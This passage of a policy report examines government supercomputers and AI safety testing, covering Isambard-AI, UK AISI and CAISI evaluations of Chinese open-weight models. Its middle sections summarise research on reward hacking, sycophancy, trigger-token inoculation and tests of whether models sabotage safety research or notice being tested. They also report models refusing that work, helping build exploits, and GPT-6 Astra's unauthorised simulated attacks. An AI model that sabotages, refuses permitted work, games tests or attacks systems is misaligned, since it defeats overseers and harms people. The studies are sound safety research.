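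Intel built the first big machine, ASCI Red, for Sandia National Laboratories from thousands of Pentium Pro processors, which it also sold for ordinary computers. In December 1996 ASCI Red became the first computer to perform a trillion calculations a second. IBM, Silicon Graphics and Compaq supplied later machines. PathForward began in 1998 with about $50 million for four companies, mostly to improve the links between processors. This was a sensible use of the money because commercial customers were already paying for faster processors, but few needed to connect ten thousand of them.

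The buying was less well organised. Each agency bought for its own purposes, and none could specify a machine far in advance because the technology changed so fast. Contracts were therefore short, and no agency could promise a supplier steady business, which was dangerous for companies that depended on the government. The National Research Council notes that about 80% of Cray's sales in 2003 were to the US government, and that its revenue fell sharply the next year after a cut in defence funding and a delay at Oak Ridge.

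The government's interests also conflicted when one part of it protected a supplier at the expense of another part that needed a computer. In 1996 the publicly funded body that runs the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) agreed to lease four Japanese NEC supercomputers for $35 million over five years. Cray complained that NEC was selling below fair value, and the Commerce Department calculated a punitive tariff of 454%. NCAR argued that Cray's alternative did not meet its minimum specifications, but it lost and could not upgrade its computers for almost two years. In 2001 Cray asked the department to remove the tariffs because it had agreed to distribute NEC's machines.

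The Department of Energy returned to ASCI's method when it wanted exascale computers, which perform a billion billion calculations a second. Its FastForward contracts began in 2012 with about $62 million for research on processors, memory and storage at companies including AMD, IBM, Intel and Nvidia. Starting in 2017, a new programme, also named PathForward, gave $258 million over three years to those four companies, Cray and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The companies had to pay at least 40% of the total cost.

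AMD used some of this support to study chips that combine a general-purpose processor and a GPU in one package. It now sells such a chip, the MI300A, which El Capitan runs on. The department's research money and its orders for Frontier and El Capitan probably mattered a good deal, because AMD's data-centre GPU business was small at the time, though AMD might have developed the chip anyway.

Argonne National Laboratory expected its Aurora supercomputer in 2018, but Intel cancelled the processor intended for it. The Department of Energy renegotiated for a much faster machine, which Intel and its partners finished installing in 2023. Even with a large contract and precise specifications, the department could not make Intel deliver on time.

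### Weapons laboratories and academic centres

The weapons programme was good at setting requirements because its purpose was fixed. Its scientists could no longer test a warhead, and they could not run secret programs on another organization's computers, so they had to make their own machines work. They could also tell a supplier which simulation had to finish, and how soon. The machines were only occasionally used for other purposes. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, engineers used Sandia's supercomputers to model the damage to its wing, and the results supported the theory that a piece of foam had caused it.

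The National Science Foundation (NSF) set up its supercomputer centres because most university scientists in the early 1980s had no access to the fastest machines. As a stopgap, the Department of Energy gave its own non-weapons researchers 800 hours a year on a Cray-1, about a month of one computer's time. In 1982 a panel under the mathematician Peter Lax recommended wider access, and an NSF report the next year proposed up to ten centres within three years. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Supercomputers* (1986), which describes these origins, also found that no single agency was in charge of federal supercomputing and warned of a shortage of people able to run all the new centres.

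The NSF's supercomputer centres opened from 1985 and served many sciences, so companies had no single problem to design a machine around. The centres influenced the industry in other ways. The NSF required their Cray computers to run UNIX, an operating system that worked on many makes of machine, which helped make UNIX the standard. Researchers at the Illinois centre also developed Mosaic, a web browser that helped popularise the internet, though nobody had planned this when the centre opened.

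By 2004 researchers were asking for much more computing time than the centres had, and the centres' machines were falling further behind the fastest ones. The programme that funded the centres ended that September with no certain successor, and the National Research Council reported that talented staff were leaving. The NSF also lost a supplier in 2011, when IBM withdrew from a contract to build the Blue Waters supercomputer for the Illinois centre because it would cost IBM more than expected. Cray built one instead.

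A public AI machine open to any researcher would resemble an NSF centre much more than ASCI. It could be very useful to science, but its operators would find it harder to agree on what to demand from a supplier. An agency that tested models for a few specified dangers would be more like the weapons laboratories.

### How long the machines lasted

Some early supercomputers stayed in use much longer than recent ones. Livermore received the first CDC 7600 in January 1969 for $5.1 million and retired it in October 1988, according to a museum placard quoted in *Freon and wire* (2026). Los Alamos kept its MANIAC II for nearly 20 years, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *100 Supercomputers Later, Los Alamos High-Performance Computing Still Supports National Security Mission*. Each new generation in the 1970s was only about four times as fast as the last. Between 1993 and 2004, the average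 performance of machines in the TOP500 grew by about 80% a year, or nearly 19-fold in five years. More recent machines have lasted five to seven years.

| Machine | Site | In service | What ended its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | Los Alamos | 2008 to March 2013 | High power use and a cheaper successor |
| Titan | Oak Ridge | 2012 to August 2019 | Oak Ridge needed its space and power for Frontier |
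| Summit | Oak Ridge | 2018 to November 2024 | A faster successor and the cost of upkeep |
| Cheyenne | NCAR, Wyoming | January 2017 to December 2023 | A faster successor, with leaks and failing parts |

Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, was the first computer to reach a thousand trillion calculations a second. Four years later it still ranked 22nd in the world, but the machine just below it did almost the same work on about a fifth of the electricity. Roadrunner also used a version of the Cell chip from Sony's PlayStation 3. IBM stopped developing that line in 2009, so programmers who had rewritten their software for it had no newer version to move to. Buying the world's fastest computer had not given Los Alamos enough influence to keep IBM developing the chip.

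Oak Ridge replaced thousands of Titan's GPUs when parts on their circuit boards began to fail, and the repairs kept it running until the laboratory needed the space. Summit was still working well when it closed, after Oak Ridge had given it an extra year for one more round of projects. By then Frontier, which was more than seven times as fast, had been running for two years.

The federal government auctioned Cheyenne, a retired supercomputer, for $480,085 in May 2024. According to the listing, it had leaking coolant connectors, and about 1% of its computing nodes had faults, mostly in their memory. The buyer also had to pay to remove it. Such machines cost tens of millions of dollars new, so the sale probably recovered around 2% of the price. Cheyenne had no GPUs, and AI chips may hold their value better. Still, the resale value of £45 million in the earlier Isambard-AI example, a fifth of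 the total bill, looks optimistic by comparison.

### Governments as customers in the AI chip market

The laboratories had influence because they were large early customers with exact requirements, and their suppliers could not easily replace them. By 2005 they had become easier to replace. The market for high-performance computing had reached $9.2 billion, most of it commercial, according to HPCwire's *Who's Driving High Performance Computing?* (2006). The National Research Council estimated that federal agencies would need about $800 million a year for the most powerful machines, or 9% of that total. But federal money still paid for most of the largest systems, so a company that wanted to build the world's fastest computer had to work with the government.

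Companies now build the largest AI systems for themselves and for each other. Nvidia's data-centre business had revenue of about $115 billion in the year to January 2025, roughly 190 times the price of El Capitan. A supplier of that size can easily do without one laboratory's order. *A critique of the call for public AI*, a 2024 blog post by someone who works in AI infrastructure, argues that a company short of staff and hardware has little reason to serve a government with unrealistic expectations when other customers pay more. The writer is far more positive about the Department of Energy's partnerships with computer makers, in which the government understands the technology and shares the risk.

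Governments have lost much of their influence over Nvidia, the market leader, but they can still get special treatment from a supplier that needs their business. Simulations of weapons and the climate need high-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, which matters little to AI developers. In 2025 Nvidia made its Blackwell Ultra chip more than 90% slower at 64-bit arithmetic than the previous Blackwell chip and used the space for low-precision arithmetic. AMD, which has a much smaller share of the market, has designed a high-precision chip, the MI430X, for Oak Ridge's next machine and other scientific supercomputers.

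Influence over chips would give a government only indirect influence over AI developers. CDC and Cray sold their main product to the weapons laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell GPUs, so the Department of Energy's supercomputer purchases do not give it comparable leverage over them as a customer. A government could try to regain that leverage by becoming a large buyer of AI models and refusing those that failed its safety requirements, but it would not need its own supercomputer to do so.

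Development contracts look more promising for safety features in hardware. Commercial buyers have little reason to pay for chips that can prove what they have been computing or enforce a licence. A government could pay chip companies to develop such features, much as ASCI paid for better links between processors, and then rent the finished chips. Buying a large machine might still help to interest the companies. El Capitan alone cost more than twice as much as the whole 2017 PathForward programme, and the chance to win an order of that size was probably worth more than the research money to many of the companies that took part.

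## The UK: Isambard-AI and the AI Security Institute

Britain bought AI chips partly for a safety team inside the government, the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers set up the Taskforce in 2023 to study the most advanced models, and it soon became the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI. On 1 November 2023, as an international AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park, ministers promised the Taskforce "priority access" to two new supercomputers. The Taskforce would use them to reduce the risks from advanced AI, including bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*.

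Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge were the first two machines of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national service that gives researchers free computing time. The government had announced £100 million for the service in March 2023 and tripled the sum at the summit, with £225 million going to Isambard-AI. Ministers expected it to help with drug discovery and clean energy as well as AI safety.

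The University of Bristol's grant terms were weaker than what the ministers promised. The terms list the Taskforce only as one of the public bodies that would share the machine with universities and non-profits. Research on frontier risks is among the listed purposes, but the project description gives no user priority and reserves no hours for safety.

### Building and opening the machine

Bristol saved time by putting Isambard-AI in a modular data centre that looks like four large shipping containers joined together. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes a machine designed for people used to renting GPUs, who can work through a web browser instead of learning the commands of a traditional supercomputer. The machine uses less than 5 megawatts.

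Isambard-AI still opened well behind schedule. The planned dates below are from the grant terms, and the actual dates are from the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*.

| Stage | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| First 168 chips | Working by the end of March 2024 | Installed in early 2024, with early users in late 2024 |
| Full machine | Working by the end of September 2024 | Installed in early 2025 and working by mid-2025 |
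| Research use of the full machine | From December 2024 | From August 2025 |

Priority access was of little use until late 2024. In July 2024, Isambard-AI was still under construction and Dawn had only about 400 chips available to early users, according to a minister's written answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A year later, Isambard-AI had its full 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn had 1,024 Intel chips. Neither number had changed by April 2026.

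Isambard-AI is large for a public machine and ranked 11th in the TOP500 in November 2025. But the whole machine has roughly a three-hundredth of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of that year.

Dawn may have been a national service only briefly. UKRI, the body that distributes most public research funding in Britain, runs an entry-level route to the AIRR. On 15 October 2026, fifteen months after the AIRR's formal launch, UKRI removed Dawn from this route and added Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine built with AMD and Dell. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* gives no reason for the change.

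UKRI also now applies the government's figure of more than £350 million by 2030 to Isambard-AI and Zenith. The figure previously referred to Isambard-AI and Dawn, so it is a poor guide to what any one machine cost. This weakens one of the reasons for thinking Isambard-AI's full cost is closer to £300 million than £225 million.

### Who gets the hours

At full use, Isambard-AI can supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published in July by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out a new way of sharing the AIRR's time. General users have one track, and scientific projects in fields chosen by the government have another. UK AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, a government body with up to £500 million to back British AI companies, each have their own track and decide how to use their hours.

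A dedicated track could be better for UK AISI than priority access. A user with priority still has to ask the operator for time, whereas UK AISI can now plan its own work and pass hours to outside partners. But the track's value depends on its size, and the government has not published how many GPU-hours UK AISI gets or uses. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the roadmap but said more detail was needed on the allocations to UK AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit.

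Much more is public about the other users. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of a year's capacity. Applicants had to work on fusion energy, medicine, materials, engineering biology, quantum technology or AI for scientific discovery. A single project could ask for 1.4 million GPU-hours, enough to run 160 chips for a year.

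The Sovereign AI Unit offers start-ups up to 1 million GPU-hours each. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* lists the first six to receive computing time. They include Prima Mente, which applies AI to biology; Cosine, which makes a coding assistant; and Twig, which uses automated laboratories to design microbes.

| Route | Intended users | Most GPU-hours per project |
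|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Newcomers and people testing their software | 10,000 |
| Rapid Access | Small companies developing AI products | 20,000 |
| Innovator | Researchers and companies trying new methods | 150,000 |
| AI open access | Projects in the chosen scientific fields | 1.4 million |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Start-ups that the unit supports | 1 million |
| UK AISI | UK AISI and the partners it chooses | Not published |

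Subtracting the known allocations from Isambard-AI's capacity does not give UK AISI's share. UKRI set aside 2 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI and Dawn for the Innovator route. Adding the 2026 science call and the maximum award for each of the six start-ups brings the total to 16 million, about a third of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The rest covers UK AISI, other science projects, small awards, maintenance and idle time, in unknown proportions. If UK AISI had 5% of the machine, it would get about 2.4 million GPU-hours a year, more than any single project in the table can request.

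DSIT also wanted to change how officials chose between projects. It complained in the roadmap that British public compute had "prioritised system utilisation over outcomes", meaning that operators kept machines full without asking enough about the value of the work. Its new principles included "big bets over small wins" and quick decisions. Officials still check how well applicants can use a large machine. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) asked researchers for some evidence that they lacked computing power, not expertise.

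Slow decisions were a particular problem for AI researchers. Alam (2025), one of the designers of Isambard-AI, noted in a slide deck that supercomputer centres may invite applications only once a year, and another group may publish the same result in the meantime. The target was to get from an idea to a running project in days or weeks. The 2026 science call came fairly close, with applications closing on 17 July and the first projects due to start on 24 August. That would still be too slow for testing a model just before its release, which is a good reason for UK AISI to have its own compute hours.

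### Mission drift or a wider mission

Isambard-AI's mission has probably widened without abandoning its original purpose. The government always intended the machine to support general research, so such work is not mission drift. UK AISI has also kept its access, and now has a formal guarantee that it lacked under the grant terms.

Safety has nevertheless become less prominent in the mission. In 2023 ministers presented the machine mainly as a way to make advanced AI safe. By 2026 the University of Bristol was describing it as a resource for use wherever it would have "the biggest impact on the UK economy", and as the source of compute for Sovereign AI. The university still listed AI security as a research area, and one of its examples was a project on how easily people can corrupt AI agents. But backing start-ups is a newer aim and has little to do with frontier risk.

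Safety researchers outside government also have no obvious route to a large award. None of the six fields in the 2026 science call is AI safety, although a project on new algorithms might qualify under AI for scientific discovery. Gateway applications for work on models that resist attack are welcome, but 10,000 GPU-hours would run only about five chips continuously for the route's three-month limit. A larger safety project may do better by working with UK AISI and using some of the institute's GPU-hours.

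The number of hours UK AISI uses on Isambard-AI would be better evidence of drift than any of these descriptions. A tenth of the machine's time would mean it is being used roughly as ministers promised, while a hundredth would mean the dedicated track is mostly symbolic, unless UK AISI has no use for more.

### Experiments on open-weight models

UK AISI's published work on the Isambard machines uses models whose weights it can obtain and alter.

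In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, UK AISI researchers Africa and Mani (2026) studied consistency training, a common way of improving models without answers written by people. A developer trains a model to agree with itself, for instance when users phrase the same question differently. Africa and Mani suspected that this might also make a bad habit more consistent. They fine-tuned copies of seven open-weight models to have one of four faults, producing 108 faulty models. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured each fault before and after.

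Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a good score. It also tended to reduce emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more widely. But it usually made sycophancy worse. The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and the training reduced this in only 12 to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Developers who use these methods therefore have reason to check for sycophancy afterwards.

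Africa and Mani say that access to Isambard made their study possible. Their compute was still limited, so they repeated the experiment only once for the two models with 70 billion weights, compared with five times for each model of up to 20 billion. The results for the largest models are therefore less certain.

UK AISI has also given outside researchers computing hours on Isambard-AI. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young et al., 2026) used the machine to test a way of stopping a model from learning bad behaviour along with useful skills. Most of the team worked at Geodesic Research, and one member was from UK AISI.

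They began with an Nvidia model of 120 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. They added a new token, a unit of text that had no meaning for the model, and trained the model on documents in which AI systems behaved badly only when this token was present. After teaching the model to hold a conversation, they fine-tuned it on dangerous financial, medical and sporting advice, always with the token in its instructions. They then removed the token to see whether the bad behaviour stopped.

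The special documents partly worked. The model that had them gave bad advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model with the same instructions but without the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. However, telling the model during fine-tuning that it was supposed to give harmful advice worked at least as well. The benefit also did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights.

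An earlier project used both public and private machines. Researchers from UK AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI removed harmful material from a model's training data, then tried to put the dangerous knowledge back by fine-tuning. According to AISI, filtering the data can be more than ten times as effective against such tampering as adding safeguards after training. The acknowledgements in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) credit the cloud company CoreWeave with donating the GPUs used to develop the filters, and another company, Prime Intellect, with fixing hardware problems during the main training. The tampering experiments ran on "the Isambard compute cluster", though the researchers don't specify which of Bristol's Isambard machines they used.

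This research is useful to anyone deciding how to release an open-weight model safely. But UK AISI could probably have done it on rented chips, since the work required weights, GPUs and skilled people more than public ownership. *Deep Ignorance* is fairly direct evidence of this, because one team did parts of the study on private hardware.

Cost would not have been a serious obstacle either. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of text. For the main model in the study by O'Brien and colleagues, the special documents, the ordinary text mixed with them and the conversation training came to about 860 million tokens:

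6 × 120 billion weights × 860 million tokens ≈ 6 × 10^20 operations

On chips sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak for this kind of training, this run would take about 430 GPU-hours and cost less than £1,000 at £2 an hour. The full study needed many more runs, but a hundred of this size would cost less than £100,000. Real runs are often less efficient, so the true cost could be several times higher, but that wouldn't change the conclusion.

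Ownership may have mattered more for availability and security. In March 2026, GPUs were almost impossible to rent, and a guaranteed share of Isambard-AI would have kept UK AISI's experiments going. A public operator can also build in the security a government user requires. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024), a paper on Isambard-AI's access system, explains that supporting the institute meant meeting extra cybersecurity and access rules, and that some uses had to follow the government's policy for classified information.

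With such a machine, the government might one day persuade a developer to hand over the weights of a closed model for testing. No developer is publicly known to have placed a closed model on Isambard-AI.

### Closed models and voluntary access

UK AISI is best known for testing closed models, which it began long before Isambard-AI opened. It had started pre-release testing by February 2024, according to its blog. Later that year, it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Isambard-AI did not open to general users until August 2025.

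A more recent study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), shows why these tests need so little hardware. It tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. Three were Claude models, including an unreleased version of Opus 4.5, and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers told each model it was an assistant inside an AI company, gave it tasks such as preparing training data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself, and looked for signs that it was deliberately doing the tasks badly.

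Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, although two of the Claude models often refused to help. One of those two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also ran the tests by playing the user and simulating the results of the tested model's actions. All the models in the experiment were therefore closed and ran on chips that their developers owned or rented. The paper does not mention Isambard-AI, and nothing in its method required it.

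How much the researchers could learn depended on the access each developer gave them. Anthropic let them read its models' full reasoning, but OpenAI did not do the same for GPT-5. Reasoning can show whether a model suspects it is being tested, in which case it may behave better than usual. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering, and the unreleased Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it in the text the researchers could see. It may have done so in its hidden reasoning, and more GPUs would not have helped them find out.

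They also depended on Anthropic to keep the unreleased model available. For one comparison, they had to use the finished version of Opus 4.5 because they no longer had access to the earlier one.

UK AISI has no legal power to demand better access. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that ministers created it without legislation and that it cannot force a company to disclose information, change a model or delay a release. It relies on voluntary arrangements. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models, signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

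These arrangements have produced critical findings. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. UK AISI has also tested the systems that AI companies use internally to monitor their models. Developers have reason to allow this testing because experts may find a weakness before criminals do. But developers can withdraw if the findings become too inconvenient.

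Isambard-AI gives the government little to bargain with. Anthropic was using more than 200 times as much computing power as Isambard-AI has at the end of 2025, so it does not need British GPU-hours. UK AISI's influence over developers comes mainly from its staff, its reputation and its position inside a government that could pass laws.

Owned chips are more useful for testing open-weight models, which requires no permission from the developer. Isambard-AI's chips are grouped into 1,362 nodes. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes and would fit on a handful of those nodes. UK AISI can therefore test even very large open-weight models there for as long as it likes, without telling the developer. It has not said where it ran its main tests of such models, including a joint test with the United States of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

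These models are also fairly close to the frontier. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So a government with its own chips could study many dangerous abilities without a developer's help, though usually some months after they first appeared in a closed model, which may by then have millions of users.

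Evaluation also requires increasing amounts of compute. UK AISI found that models can solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more compute, so a test that allows too little may underestimate what a model can do. Isambard-AI can supply the extra GPU-hours for longer tests of open-weight models, but for closed models UK AISI needs money for the developer's service or a more generous agreement with the developer.

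### The conditions that users accept

The government has much more power over the people who use its machines. Under its general rules, every AIRR project must take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. Companies must also contribute to the cost of their projects. On the Gateway route, for example, free compute can cover up to 70% of the cost of a small company's feasibility study, but no more than 25% of a large company's experimental development.

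All users sign access agreements. In April 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what contracts, monitoring and audits prevented people from using the AIRR to train models in breach of copyright. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, said users must follow UK law. If the operators suspect a breach, they can investigate, suspend the user or withdraw the computing time. She did not describe any routine monitoring or audit in her answer, which UK Parliament published.

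Ministers could use the same agreements for safety, for instance by requiring any start-up that trains a powerful model on Isambard-AI to let UK AISI test it before release. The guidance for the 2026 science call includes questions for applicants about ethics and responsible research, but it does not require such a test. A testing rule would give the government real leverage over companies that need free GPU-hours, but not over the leading developers. The government could also attach the rule to cloud credits, so it would not need to own the machine.

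Owning the machine does make it easier to enforce one condition, that UKRI and the government can pause a project on the AIRR to make room for "urgent national requirements". If officials suddenly needed thousands of chips to examine a dangerous open-weight model, they could take them from other users, up to the machine's capacity. A long-term lease on a whole cluster might give them the same right. But if they had given twenty companies credits for several commercial clouds, stopping those projects would not necessarily free any chips for the government, because the cloud companies could sell the capacity to someone else.

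### Ageing systems and rented capacity

DSIT warned in July 2025 that most of Britain's public research computing systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. Isambard-AI was new and not among them, but it will eventually need a successor too. DSIT promised to provide funding over several years and replace old machines regularly, so that future systems would not all reach the end of their lives at once.

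It may need better records to plan this. In a June 2026 answer published by UK Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told an MP that the department had no central record of when the chips in Isambard-AI and Dawn were bought. He explained that the universities and their suppliers had bought the hardware in stages. Bristol and Cambridge may well have the dates, but a department planning to spend more than £1 billion on the AIRR should probably have them too.

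That money is supposed to increase the AIRR's computing power twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, or about 1.8 times a year. Public clusters worldwide have grown at about the same rate, but private ones have grown much faster. If private clusters kept up their pace, the AIRR could meet its target and still end the decade with a much smaller share of the world's AI compute.

DSIT plans to keep its own dedicated supercomputers for training models and other work that needs closely linked chips, and to rent cloud capacity for inference and sudden increases in demand. This division makes financial sense because owning hardware costs less than renting it only if it is used steadily.

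The UK government took the first step in July 2026, when its *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small and medium-sized companies credits worth up to £400,000 each to spend with approved cloud providers. Officials planned to choose about 20 projects, which would make the pilot worth about £8 million. At £2 an hour, the largest award would buy 200,000 GPU-hours, a fifth of what the Sovereign AI Unit can give a start-up on Isambard-AI.

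Companies had one week to apply, and officials expected to begin setting up the successful projects in August. Isambard-AI, by comparison, took nearly two years to go from funding to general use. The Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory, was to distribute the credits and provide software engineers to projects that needed them. The government will survey both successful and unsuccessful applicants, which should produce better evidence on the benefits of cloud credits than Britain has had so far.

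The government still plans to own machines, however. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) invites British organisations to host a new £750 million AI supercomputer. The first part should open in early 2028 and the rest in the financial year 2029–30. The complete machine will need 20 to 30 megawatts, at least four times as much power as Isambard-AI. DSIT plans to commit £150 million of the budget to buying new kinds of inference chip and to spend another £250 million on specialised hardware. Like the American weapons laboratories, it hopes to encourage suppliers by being an early customer.

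DSIT will control who can use the new machine, whichever organisation hosts it, and could reserve part of it for UK AISI. DSIT's invitation to hosts describes the AIRR as the computing power behind Sovereign AI and the government's plans for AI in science, but does not mention UK AISI.

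## The United States: model testing on rented chips

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of UK AISI, tests open-weight models on chips in commercial-style cloud data centres. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and the Trump administration renamed it again in autumn 2026.

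### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its staff ran the model on cloud-based H200s and B200s, two newer Nvidia chips than the H100, and gave it nine benchmarks, or standard sets of problems, in five areas. CAISI (2026) published these scores on 1 May, alongside those of leading American models:

| Area | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
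|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
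| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

The science and mathematics benchmarks are mostly exam questions. In the hacking and software benchmarks, the model works as an agent: it runs commands, reads the results and tries again. CAISI capped this work at 1 million tokens per problem on CTF-Archive-Diamond and PortBench, and at 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. It counted text the model writes in full and text the model reads at a much lower weight.

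A badly configured server can make a model look worse than it is. To rule this out, CAISI repeated a test DeepSeek had run, GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result.

CAISI then combined the scores with a method from educational testing, item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each problem as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

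probability of solving the problem = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a problem by ten, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the problems that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. Most of the difference comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 at mathematics but did much worse on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose problems are not public. A developer can train a model on public problems, deliberately or by accident, which may explain part of the gap. But the model also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so it may be weaker at long tasks.

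The eight-month figure is rough. CAISI weighted the five areas equally, and different weights would change the figure. CAISI also has some interest in the result, since its job includes comparing American models with those of rival countries. But it committed to the benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes it harder to pick ones that favor American companies.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI used the same approach for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and finished the assessment 22 days after the release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at release. It matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 at hacking. Those lags of about six and four months fit UK AISI's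 estimate of four to seven months for cyber tasks.

Because CAISI ran the weights itself, it could also test the model's safeguards without any filters that Z.ai might add to its own service. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to help on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on real software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. These results probably understate the risk, because CAISI did not test a version with the safeguards removed, and anyone who has the weights can remove them.

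Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was harder to test. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had run only a selection of their hacking tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain.

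One test was a simulated company network with about 20 computers. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between 28 and 29 for the best American models. The network had no defenders and was built with a way in, so a real company would be harder to attack.

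A government supercomputer would probably not have made the Kimi K3 test more thorough, since the institutes published their results before the weights were due to be released. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai later held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. During such a delay, even an open-weight developer controls who can test the model and how.

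### The GPU-hours needed for a test

CAISI has not published how many GPU-hours it uses, but its reports contain enough detail for a rough estimate. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). CAISI ran a version that stores each weight in one byte, so it takes up about 753 gigabytes. An ordinary server with eight H200s has about 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold the model and leave memory for running it.

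Suppose the model used its whole token budget on every agent problem, and that PortBench, whose size is not public, has 100 problems:

- **CTF-Archive-Diamond:** 285 problems × 1 million tokens = 285 million
- **SWE-Bench Verified:** 489 problems × 500,000 tokens ≈ 245 million
- **PortBench:** 100 problems × 1 million tokens = 100 million

The total is 630 million tokens. Rounding up to a billion leaves room for the exam questions and the safeguard tests. If the server works on many problems at once and writes 1,000 tokens a second in total, which is a cautious figure, the calculation is:

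1 billion tokens ÷ (1,000 tokens a second × 3,600 seconds) × 8 chips ≈ 2,200 GPU-hours

That costs about $10,000 at $4.56 an hour, Ornn's price for an H200 in early September 2026. This seems to be the right order of magnitude, since DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million tokens generated by V4 Pro, or about $3,500 for a billion.

The estimate could easily be several times too low. If the server handled one problem at a time, at 100 tokens a second, the test would need about 22,000 GPU-hours and cost $100,000. It would take one server almost four months, so CAISI would have needed six servers to finish in 22 days. Raising the token budgets tenfold, to give the model a better chance on hard problems, would raise the cost similarly.

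Isambard-AI supplies 2,200 GPU-hours in about 25 minutes and 22,000 in about four hours. CAISI published four assessments of Chinese models in 2026, counting a later one of GLM-5.3. The costs of running four such tests a year would be roughly as follows, using Isambard-AI's lower cost estimate for the machines that CAISI would own:

| Arrangement | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Rent only the hours used | $40,000 to $400,000 |
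| Rent 64 chips for four separate months | $850,000 |
| Own 64 chips | $700,000 |
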